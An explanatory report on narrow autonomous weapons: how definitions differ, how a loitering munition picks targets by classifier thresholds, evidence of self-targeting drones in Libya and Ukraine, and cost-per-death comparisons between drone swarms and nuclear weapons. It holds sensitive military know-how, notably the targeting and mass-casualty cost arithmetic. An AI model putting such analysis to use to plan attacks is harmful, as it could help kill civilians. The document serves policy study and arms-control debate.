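# Risks from narrow autonomous weapons that lack general intelligence

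## What is a narrow autonomous weapon, and how does it choose a target?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. Its function makes it autonomous, whatever its shape, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Most look like a small aircraft, a missile or a gun on a ship's deck, rather than the mechanical soldier suggested by "killer robot", a term newspapers and campaigners often use. Some are decades old. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s.

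States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

People already have rifles, artillery and nuclear missiles. A weapon that picks its own target might add a new kind of danger, or it might mostly give people more of the destructive power they already had. Which is true depends on what the machine does and when a person stops being involved.

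### Three wordings

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition dates from the directive's first version in 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but it may change. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon ninety days to review and update the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported what was probably the same order on 8 June, which would put the deadline around the start of September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since.

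The UN wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which CCW members work on the subject. Paragraph 25 of a report it adopted in September 2026 describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The CCW has 128 member states, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the text binds none of them.

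Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the laws of war, has described autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The word "triggered" makes it clearer than "select" does that the target sets off the attack by matching a description.

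The three definitions overlap on almost every weapon people worry about but differ on marginal cases. The UN's wording requires a death, unlike the Pentagon's. The UN text also adds the verb "identify", which delegates fought over in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists it among the most debated issues of the week. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the Chair put the word back into the draft for 2026. The verb can matter because a weapon has to do all three things in the UN text to count. If a person does the identifying, a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition.

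The definitions differ more on whether capability alone makes a weapon autonomous. Before the Group adopted paragraph 25, its Chair recorded an understanding that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended (the United Nations transcript is machine-generated and unofficial). Just Security reads the Pentagon's test as covering only weapons that are able *and authorized* to select and attack targets alone. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Under the Pentagon's test, as Just Security applies it, armies therefore run the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it plausibly counts as autonomous on the Chair's reading, at least if the approval step is only a setting.

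For judging risk, it seems more useful to classify a weapon by what it does in a given attack. The same drone then counts as autonomous only in attacks where its users let it pick targets instead of approving each one. Outsiders often cannot tell whether users approved the targets.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy tanks behind enemy lines with loitering munitions, armed drones that circle an area and dive on a target when they find one. The details are invented, but the order of events is typical.

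1. Months or years ahead, engineers build a target profile. They train image-recognition software on labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and much else, and somebody fixes the score that an object must reach before the weapon may attack it.
2. Perhaps an hour ahead, a commander sets the limits: a box of five by five kilometres, a window of forty minutes, tanks only. Any human judgement about who else might be in the box has to happen here.
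3. An operator launches the drones. This is the last thing that a person has to do.
4. Cameras and other sensors collect data over the box. Nobody makes a decision at this stage.
5. The software detects, classifies and tracks. Detecting means marking a patch of the picture as an object. Classifying means giving that object a score for each category the software knows. Tracking means linking the object from one frame to the next, so that a tank passing behind trees remains one tank. Nobody need be watching.
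6. An object inside the box, within the forty minutes, scores above the threshold for "tank", and the drone dives. No person chose this vehicle. Somebody chose the threshold, long before, without having seen it.

People choose the kind of target in advance, but they may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. In some systems, an operator watches and can call off the attack. This amounts to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners ask for only if the operator has the time, and a reason, to doubt the weapon's choice.

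The threshold is where a classification error becomes a strike on the wrong vehicle, and a little arithmetic shows who controls the error rate. Let the box hold $T$ tanks and $C$ civilian vehicles. Suppose a share $d$ of the tanks and a share $f$ of the civilian vehicles score above the threshold, and there are enough drones to hit them all. The share of strikes that go wrong is then about

$$\frac{fC}{dT + fC}$$

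If drones search an area containing ten tanks and 200 civilian trucks, and strike each tank with probability $d = 0.9$ and each truck with probability $f = 0.02$, they hit nine tanks and four trucks on average, so nearly a third of the strikes are wrong. With the same software but only five trucks in the area, about one strike in ninety is wrong. Raising the threshold for a strike would lower $f$ but usually $d$ as well, so the drones would kill fewer truck drivers but miss more tanks.

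The commander who draws the box therefore affects the error rate at least as much as the engineer does, but may have no good estimate of $f$ for that landscape in that weather. This is why the ICRC wanted the UN text to keep its requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The final version dropped the reference to them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

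### From mines to swarms

The same sequence, with some steps missing or very crude, describes weapons that nobody would call intelligent.

| System | What sets off the attack | What a person chose | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Weight on a plate | Where to lay it | By the letter, yes |
| Ship-defence gun | Radar track of a fast incoming object | When to switch it on; the crew can usually stop it | Yes, under supervision |
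| Radar-seeking loitering munition | A signal that matches an enemy radar | Area and type of radar | Yes |
| Drone with terminal guidance | An operator's choice; software steers the last stretch | The particular target | No |
| Self-targeting swarm | Objects that match a profile | Area, time and type of target | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | An operator's command | Each target and each attack | No |
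| Decision-support system | Nothing; it produces a list of proposed targets | Whether to attack anything on the list | No |

A weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated. A pressure mine contains no software, and its "target profile" is anything heavy enough to set it off, but once a soldier arms it, no human has any further say in what it attacks. It also has no time limit, which is much of the reason mines go on killing after wars end. Mines show that weapons have long been able to attack without a human involved at that moment, although states regulate mines under separate rules and few people mean mines when they talk about autonomous weapons.

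Terminal guidance uses far more computing but gives the weapon less autonomy. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing the radio link, but a human had picked that target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones' software could hold the course without a signal. Much the same hardware becomes an autonomous weapon if software chooses the target instead of the operator. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia did this with the V2U, a loitering munition first reported in February 2025.

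A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. It is autonomous in the relevant sense when the drones find targets that match a profile and divide them up among themselves, but not when a person assigns every target.

The hard cases are those in which a person has chosen a group of targets. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the software would have to determine which tanks those are, and that looks a lot like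 selecting targets. The UN Chair drew a similar line. A formation that the attackers themselves identified can count as a human choice, but not a category such as "tanks" within which the system works out what to hit.

A remotely piloted drone is the easiest system to exclude from the category of autonomous weapons, because its operator chooses each target and steers or approves each attack. Decision-support systems are also excluded because the software only proposes targets and people decide whether to attack, but this exclusion is less certain. People may approve whatever the software proposes, and the legal definition may cover some of these systems. An earlier UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. It would not have covered a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery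 can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that sensors and analysis software in a network may now fall within the definition simply because they could supply data to an autonomous weapon. If so, a program that only proposes targets to people could become part of an autonomous weapon when somebody connects its output to a drone.

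### What "narrow" means

A narrow system is software that does one bounded task, such as recognising a vehicle, and cannot reason outside it. The program in the tank-hunting drone turns pixels into scores. It has no information about why the tank is there, whether the crew is trying to surrender or whether the war has ended. It also has no aims of its own and cannot plan, so the fear that a very capable AI might pursue goals against its makers' wishes, by means they did not foresee, does not apply to it.

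That removes one source of danger but leaves others. Users can point the weapon at the wrong people, and it will obey. The software can also be wrong, and a great many weapons can run it. Tired soldiers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or get noticed, but a thousand drones with the same classifier can all make the same mistake at the same time.

Errors matter legally because international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, imposes two duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objects. A tank is always a military object, but a bus is one only while an army uses it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military gain. It requires a judgement about each attack, so a strike on a tank that is lawful on an empty road may be unlawful beside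 a full hospital.

Distinction and proportionality both depend on context, which a narrow system does not have. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The bus looks the same in both cases. The ICRC proposes that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That would help with distinction but do less for proportionality, because a tank beside a hospital would still qualify as a target, and the commander who set the attack area would have to have known about the hospital to take it into account.

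### What would count as a new kind of risk

Campaigners and officials make large claims about these weapons. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted its deputy director for arms, Verity Coyle, on their "existential dangers". Others see them as better missiles. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "new" should mean, so it helps to set some tests in advance.

- **Harm.** Can somebody now do a harm that nobody could do before by any means? Nuclear-armed missiles passed this test when they made it possible to destroy a large country within hours.
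- **Access.** Is an old harm now within reach of people who used to lack the money, the skill or the followers for it? The UN human rights office made a claim of this type when it warned, as Anews reported, that armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people.
- **Restraint.** Has something that used to hold people back gone away? A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, for instance, and a drone that needs no soldier takes that refusal out of the world.

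A weapon that fails all three tests adds to an existing risk rather than creating a new one, even if armies buy millions of them. Numbers and price matter only through their effect on the tests. For example, a weapon passes the access test if a fall in price lets a gang afford to carry out a massacre with it, but a fall that only saves a defence ministry money changes little.

Some of the tests are easier to pass than others. A weapon that passes only the access or restraint test kills in familiar ways, but it changes how often such killing happens and who does it. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether this is a new kind of risk or an old one made more likely. For most purposes, the label matters less than which test the weapon passed, because the remedies differ. For example, controls on sales and components address access, but not the loss of restraint when a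 government no longer needs willing soldiers.

Each test also needs to compare the weapon with the same weapon under a person's control. A cheap drone that chases a man across a field is frightening, but a pilot may well be steering it, in which case the danger comes from cheap flight and explosives. The risks of autonomy include only what the drone could not have done under a pilot's control. At first sight, autonomy lets the weapon keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and lets one person launch far more weapons than he could steer.

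## Where are such weapons in use, and how well do they work?

For decades, armies have used weapons that choose their own targets, mostly against radars and incoming missiles. Evidence that such weapons also attack vehicles, buildings or people is more recent, and nearly all of it comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most of the "AI drones" in that war have only terminal guidance, but a smaller number probably search for targets themselves.

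The evidence varies a lot in quality. A state's admission about its own forces is fairly strong evidence, and so is wreckage that outsiders can examine. A state's claim about its enemy is weaker, because the state has a stake in what people believe. Journalists' reports are as reliable as their sources. Manufacturers' claims about their own products deserve the least trust, since autonomy helps sell drones.

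### Radars and missiles

The clearest case is the Harpy, the Israeli drone that hunts radar transmitters. It can circle for up to nine hours, which matters because crews often switch their radars off to avoid attracting such weapons. Its maker openly advertises it as autonomous, according to a 2021 article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In the same article, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn explained that the Harpy worries people less than newer weapons do because a child walking down a street does not carry a high-powered radar, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

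Guns that defend ships against missiles have a similarly narrow job. In 2021 the ICRC said armies were using autonomous weapons mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close human supervision. The later cases are more worrying because they seem to lack some of those limits.

### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, broke out of Tripoli and chased the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it called "a true 'fire, forget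 and find' capability".

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter drone that dives onto its target. A person can steer it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Several newspapers took the panel's words to mean that robots had hunted and killed people on their own for the first time.

The words do not establish that, because the panel put piloted drones and autonomous weapons in one list joined by "or", so a pilot may have carried out any given attack. The panel described how users had programmed the Kargu-2s but did not identify any strike in which one found a target without a link to its operator, or any person whom one killed. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle, which makes it even harder to attribute deaths to one weapon. Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied autonomous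 use. West Point's Lieber Institute, in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), agreed that the panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone.

Some of the coverage also reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's paragraph that phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems.

STM, the maker of the Kargu-2, claimed in its publicity that the drone used machine learning against targets including a "person". After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). STM had commercial or diplomatic reasons for both statements, so neither is strong evidence, and an autonomous kill in Libya remains possible but unconfirmed.

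### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small explosive drone whose pilot sees through its camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. Jammers fill the radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024, found standard FPVs "highly susceptible" to jamming and came home disillusioned.

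Jammers also block satellite navigation. To navigate without it, some Ukrainian drones compare the roads and rivers under their cameras with stored satellite pictures, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The system is only for navigation, but it means the drone carries a camera and small computer, which it would also need to choose targets.

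The link between a drone and its operator can fail even without jamming. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the problem to Business Insider (reported in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). Ukraine, which has the smaller army, would also like one operator to run several drones at once. Drone pilots have become prime targets, so both sides have a reason to reduce the number they need.

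Both armies also counter jamming by steering some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. StrategyPage's *Winning* puts the share at 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones, but cites no source for either figure. A cable keeps the pilot in control of the attack, but it has to reach all the way to the target, so it is useless for a drone that flies 200 kilometres. The pressure to use autonomy is therefore probably greatest at long range.

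### What happens after the link is lost

With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then finds it in each new video frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link to the operator drops, the software keeps steering until the drone hits something. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that fits different drones, works this way. So do some of the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's long-range Shaheds. As RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) explains, an operator locks the target and the interceptor then flies to it alone.

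A pilot in the Kharkiv region, call sign Mex, hit what looked like a Russian tank from about 20 kilometres away, and said there was "absolutely no way" he would have reached it without the guidance (The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, relaying Reuters).

With this guidance, the operator can no longer call off the attack once the link drops, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases used guidance of this kind, which had spread widely by 2026. The Ukrainian ministry counts more than 70 AI or machine-vision systems in use for attacking targets, and more than 200 companies making AI drones (LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026)).

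### Drones said to find their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya exploded next to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team concluded from the debris that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where software was to choose the exact target. They thought the target was most likely propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

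The investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas. About six flew together, and none gave off a radio signal, according to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so the experts could examine stored terrain pictures and code that, they said, showed which objects the drone was meant to attack. On 3 July, before the deaths, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash had already claimed that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, as reported by Костенко (2026) in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*.

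This is probably the best-documented autonomous attack on anything other than a radar or a missile, but the evidence is incomplete. The reporters saw and photographed two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the module was. The reporters do not seem to have seen the remains of the drone that killed three people. Only Ukrainian experts, who work for or alongside one side in the war, have described the code. Without the code, the minicomputer is weak evidence of autonomy, because several other types of Russian weapon carry one too.

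It is also unclear what the software did wrong, if anything. The drone hit a wall on its way in, and there is no evidence in the published account that it mistook a person for a propane tank, or even that it had picked a tank when it crashed. People chose to send an explosive to a petrol station in a city, and a drone under a pilot's control could have killed the same three people. The case is good evidence that Russia lets software make the final choice of target, but much weaker evidence that this choice caused the deaths.

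Another Russian drone, the V2U, has a longer record. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. Observers on the battlefield described V2Us choosing targets independently and flying in groups, apparently using painted markings to keep track of one another. The analysis rests on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, so "likely" seems about right. CSIS mentions civilian casualties from these drones, but its researcher Kateryna Bondar told the New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a self-targeting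 Russian drone.

The strongest evidence of Ukraine using such weapons comes from Mykhailo Fedorov. In July 2026, after losing his post as defence minister, he admitted that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-held Crimea that choose their own targets. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

The Hornet is harder to classify. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and let the AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon. But Zhluktenko says that people still largely choose the targets, and that the Hornet has a lock that finishes the attack when contact breaks.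 RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the Hornet as operating "semi-autonomously". These accounts could all be right about different attacks. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from the same company, can work with or without a pilot, according to Ukrainian soldiers' account in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert told the news agency UNN that it was too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons and that he expected operators to stay. He then described a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for the target and identifies it independently after losing contact. If it then attacks, it is an autonomous weapon under every definition in the previous section.

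The most dramatic report of these weapons in use is also the least well supported. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported a test from two years earlier, in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers (Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026)). If this happened, it preceded every other reported autonomous killing in the war. But the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes that New Scientist's source was one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, so the claim comes from the industry that makes the drones. A drone that attacks everything it meets hardly selects targets at all, and in that respect it resembles a mine.

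### How often they hit

The obvious way to test the guidance would be to fly one type of drone many times with it and many times without it, against the same jamming, and compare the hit rates. No army seems to have published such a test. The Bumblebee is said to score direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time, but it is unclear who counted the hits or what the rate would have been without the software.

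The best substitute is a range test that the Ukrainian ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology agency, announced in September 2026. The news site Censor.NET gives the rules in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven makers each had up to three attempts to score two hits, and six succeeded.

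That sounds impressive, but three attempts say little about a hit rate. If a drone hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least two hits in three is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time passes 78 per cent of the time. Even if all seven products had a true hit rate of only 60 per cent, six or more would pass roughly one time in four. The result makes a very low hit rate unlikely, but it does not show whether the modules are fairly good or excellent. The published rules also do not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The test measured whether a drone could hit a vehicle, so a drone that would also have hit an ambulance could have passed.

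The hit rate of Russia's Shahed-type drones, most of which fly to preset coordinates, varies widely with conditions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 40 to 50 per cent of all drones launched reached a target on days when Russia sent 100 to 200. The rate fell to 5 per cent in some very large or deep attacks and peaked at 66 per cent on one day in August 2025. If the hit rate can vary more than tenfold with the size and depth of the attack, a claim that AI guidance doubles or triples it means little unless the comparison holds size and depth constant.

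Guidance probably still helps. It is clearly useful to soldiers who lose their link to the weapon before impact, and Ukraine keeps buying more. The ministry reports that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it has not given the starting number or said what share of all strikes these hits make up.

A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). "Guidance and targeting" could mean that the software found the target or only that it finished the attack. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes, while operators still actively control some of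 those sent against high-value targets. This account is evidence that the drones fly autonomously, but not that they choose their own targets.

### How many drones, and how many casualties

Axe estimated in July 2026 that Ukraine makes millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of mid-range drones a year. The published figures for Russia are plans from its draft strategy for unmanned aviation, which aims for about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, according to CSIS. CSIS describes these as large-scale systems, so the figures presumably leave out most small FPVs and are a poor guide to Russia's current output. Neither country's total shows how many drones can choose a target, which is the number that would matter for mass killing by autonomous swarms.

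Ukraine's ministry says that drones destroy more than 80 per cent of confirmed enemy targets, and that its forces filmed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025 (DroneXL's *Ukraine drones destroy 80 enemy targets* (2026)). Nearly a third of the strikes hit personnel, some 62,000 hit light vehicles and 29,000 hit heavy armour. The 80 per cent is a share of targets, many of which are machines, and not a share of casualties. Casualties also can't be calculated from the number of strikes on personnel, because one strike may kill several soldiers or none, and two drones may hit the same soldier.

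A count of filmed strikes leaves out the misses, so it doesn't give a hit rate either, but it can give a rough upper limit. If "millions" of FPVs means at least two million a year, Ukraine recorded at most about four strikes for every ten FPVs it built. The limit is rough because some drones sit in storage, some hits go unfilmed, and some larger drones drop bombs and return for further strikes.

The great majority of these strikes in 2025 probably had a human pilot. The 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026 equal only about a twentieth of the strikes that Ukraine filmed in an average quarter of 2025, and that figure compares Hornet launches with filmed hits. Neither government has published separate casualty figures for autonomous drones. The three people in Zaporizhzhia and the two soldiers near Bakhmut account for most of the specific deaths publicly attributed to these drones, and each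 attribution has problems.

### Outside Ukraine

There is much less evidence from other wars in 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has reason to publicise new cases, yet its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) names only Ukraine as an example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The briefing links American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza to "military AI more broadly", which includes the Israeli software that proposes targets to human officers. There also seem to be no well-documented autonomous strikes in Sudan, but some may have gone undocumented, since few wars have as many investigators examining drone wreckage as Ukraine's.

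### What wreckage can prove

An autonomous strike leaves much the same physical evidence as a piloted one. Kallenborn said of Libya, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Investigators have to work from whatever survives the explosion, and most of it doesn't clearly show which mode was used.

| What investigators find | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
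|---|---|---|
| No antenna, no radio signal | A pilot on a radio link | A preset route, or a pilot on a cable if the spool is missing too |
| A camera and a small computer | A blind flight to coordinates | Navigation by landmarks, with no choice of target |
| Stored terrain pictures | A flight that relied only on satellite navigation | How the drone chose its target |
| Code that recognises kinds of target | A weapon with no ability to select | Whether that function was on, and whether a person had already marked a target |

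According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, missing antennas alone would not have shown that the drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target. The main evidence was the code.

The problem is worse for drones that can strike with or without an operator's approval, such as the Hornet or the Bumblebee. They have a radio or satellite link whether or not anybody uses it, so an antenna in the debris does not show that a person approved the strike. Only the flight's records of what the operator saw, what the operator pressed, and when the link dropped could settle the question. Those records belong to the army that launched the drone, which has little reason to release them after killing the wrong people. The experts in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian module because it was not encrypted, and encrypting future modules would be easy.

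## Could a swarm of cheap drones kill as many people as a nuclear weapon?

Several prominent scientists think self-targeting drones could kill 100,000 people in one attack, about as many as a small nuclear bomb dropped on a city. The deaths publicly blamed on such drones have come two or three at a time. Many states could probably afford the drones for such an attack, but it is much less clear that the drones would reach that many people, and most of the disagreement is about this.

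### One attacker and a million weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva in 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) recalls that campaigners then worried mostly about accidents, such as a robot that shoots a child holding a toy gun. He came to see this focus as a strategic mistake. He worried instead that one person could use as many weapons as he could afford, because weapons that need no supervision can all attack at once. He expected them to become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

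"Scalable" is a computing term. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls a system scalable if its user can increase its impact just by having more of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell gives the example of Google, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people. Rifles don't scale this way because somebody has to aim each one.

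The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark make the same argument. They co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) uses the argument to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths with very little support. He contrasts this with guns and tanks, where deaths grow roughly in line with the number of people involved. FLI's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* goes further and claims that the harm depends solely on the number of weapons. That seems too strong, since people still have to make, move and launch the drones.

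How much autonomy adds depends on how fast the attacker wants to kill. Aguirre's estimate, set out below, implies that killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones. If each flight takes a pilot half an hour, finishing the attack in an hour would take 100,000 pilots. Over a year, about 55 pilots could make the same number of flights if each made ten a day. Ukraine's mostly piloted strikes suggest that cheap drones can already kill a great many people in a long war. Autonomy matters most for killing that many before anyone can respond, as nuclear weapons can.

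In 2017 Russell and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that recognise their victims. An arms company's chief executive shows off the drones, and unknown attackers then use them against the US Congress and students in several countries. The fictional company claims that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city, as Kallenborn recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute. Some of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. At the CCW meeting where the film premiered, Russia's ambassador asked angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" He said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

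Less than a decade later, Russia itself has probably used autonomous weapons in combat. But no state is publicly known to mass-produce tiny, face-recognising drones like those in the film.

### What a death would cost

Aguirre assumes that a drone would cost 100 dollars in mass production and that half of the drones would succeed. He then doubles the cost to pay for delivery. The sum is

$$\text{cost per death} = \frac{\text{price of a drone} \times \text{delivery factor}}{\text{share of drones that kill}} = \frac{100 \times 2}{0.5} = 400$$

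At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Aguirre considers such a swarm about as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and much cheaper to develop.

*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, 2022) gives prices for nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs an estimated 4.9 million dollars, and a B-52H bomber that carries twenty of them costs another 42 million. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs 48.5 million. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from 18 to 53 million.

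The costs per death in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that each weapon gets through and kills 200,000 people. Aguirre cites this death toll for a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco, which would injure another 400,000. He puts the cost of developing nuclear weapons only at "billions", so the five billion dollars used in the table is an assumption.

| Weapon | What the price covers | Dollars per death |
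|---|---|---|
| B61 bomb | Bomb and a twentieth of a B-52H | 35 |
| North Korean warhead | Warhead only | 90–265 |
| Minuteman III | Missile and three warheads, all used on one city | 240 |
| Swarm, half the drones kill | Drones and delivery | 400 |
| Swarm, one drone in ten kills | Drones and delivery | 2,000 |
| North Korean warhead, one of ten built | Warhead and a tenth of the development cost | 2,600–2,800 |
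| Swarm, one drone in a hundred kills | Drones and delivery | 20,000 |

If development costs are excluded, every nuclear weapon in the table costs less per death than the swarm. At Aguirre's price, a swarm could not match the B61's cost per death even if every drone killed someone. About three in four drones would have to kill someone for the swarm to match the most expensive North Korean warhead.

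When development costs are included, whether bombs or drones are cheaper depends on how many bombs a state wants. If it wants ten, a swarm is cheaper as long as at least 8 per cent of the drones kill. If it wants a hundred, development adds only 250 dollars a death to the cost of the bombs, and the bombs and the swarm cost roughly the same at Aguirre's success rate. If it wants a thousand, the bombs should be cheaper. These comparisons favour the swarm, because Aguirre's calculation leaves out the swarm's development costs. A drone programme that cost 500 million dollars would add 2,500 dollars a death to an attack that killed 200,000 people.

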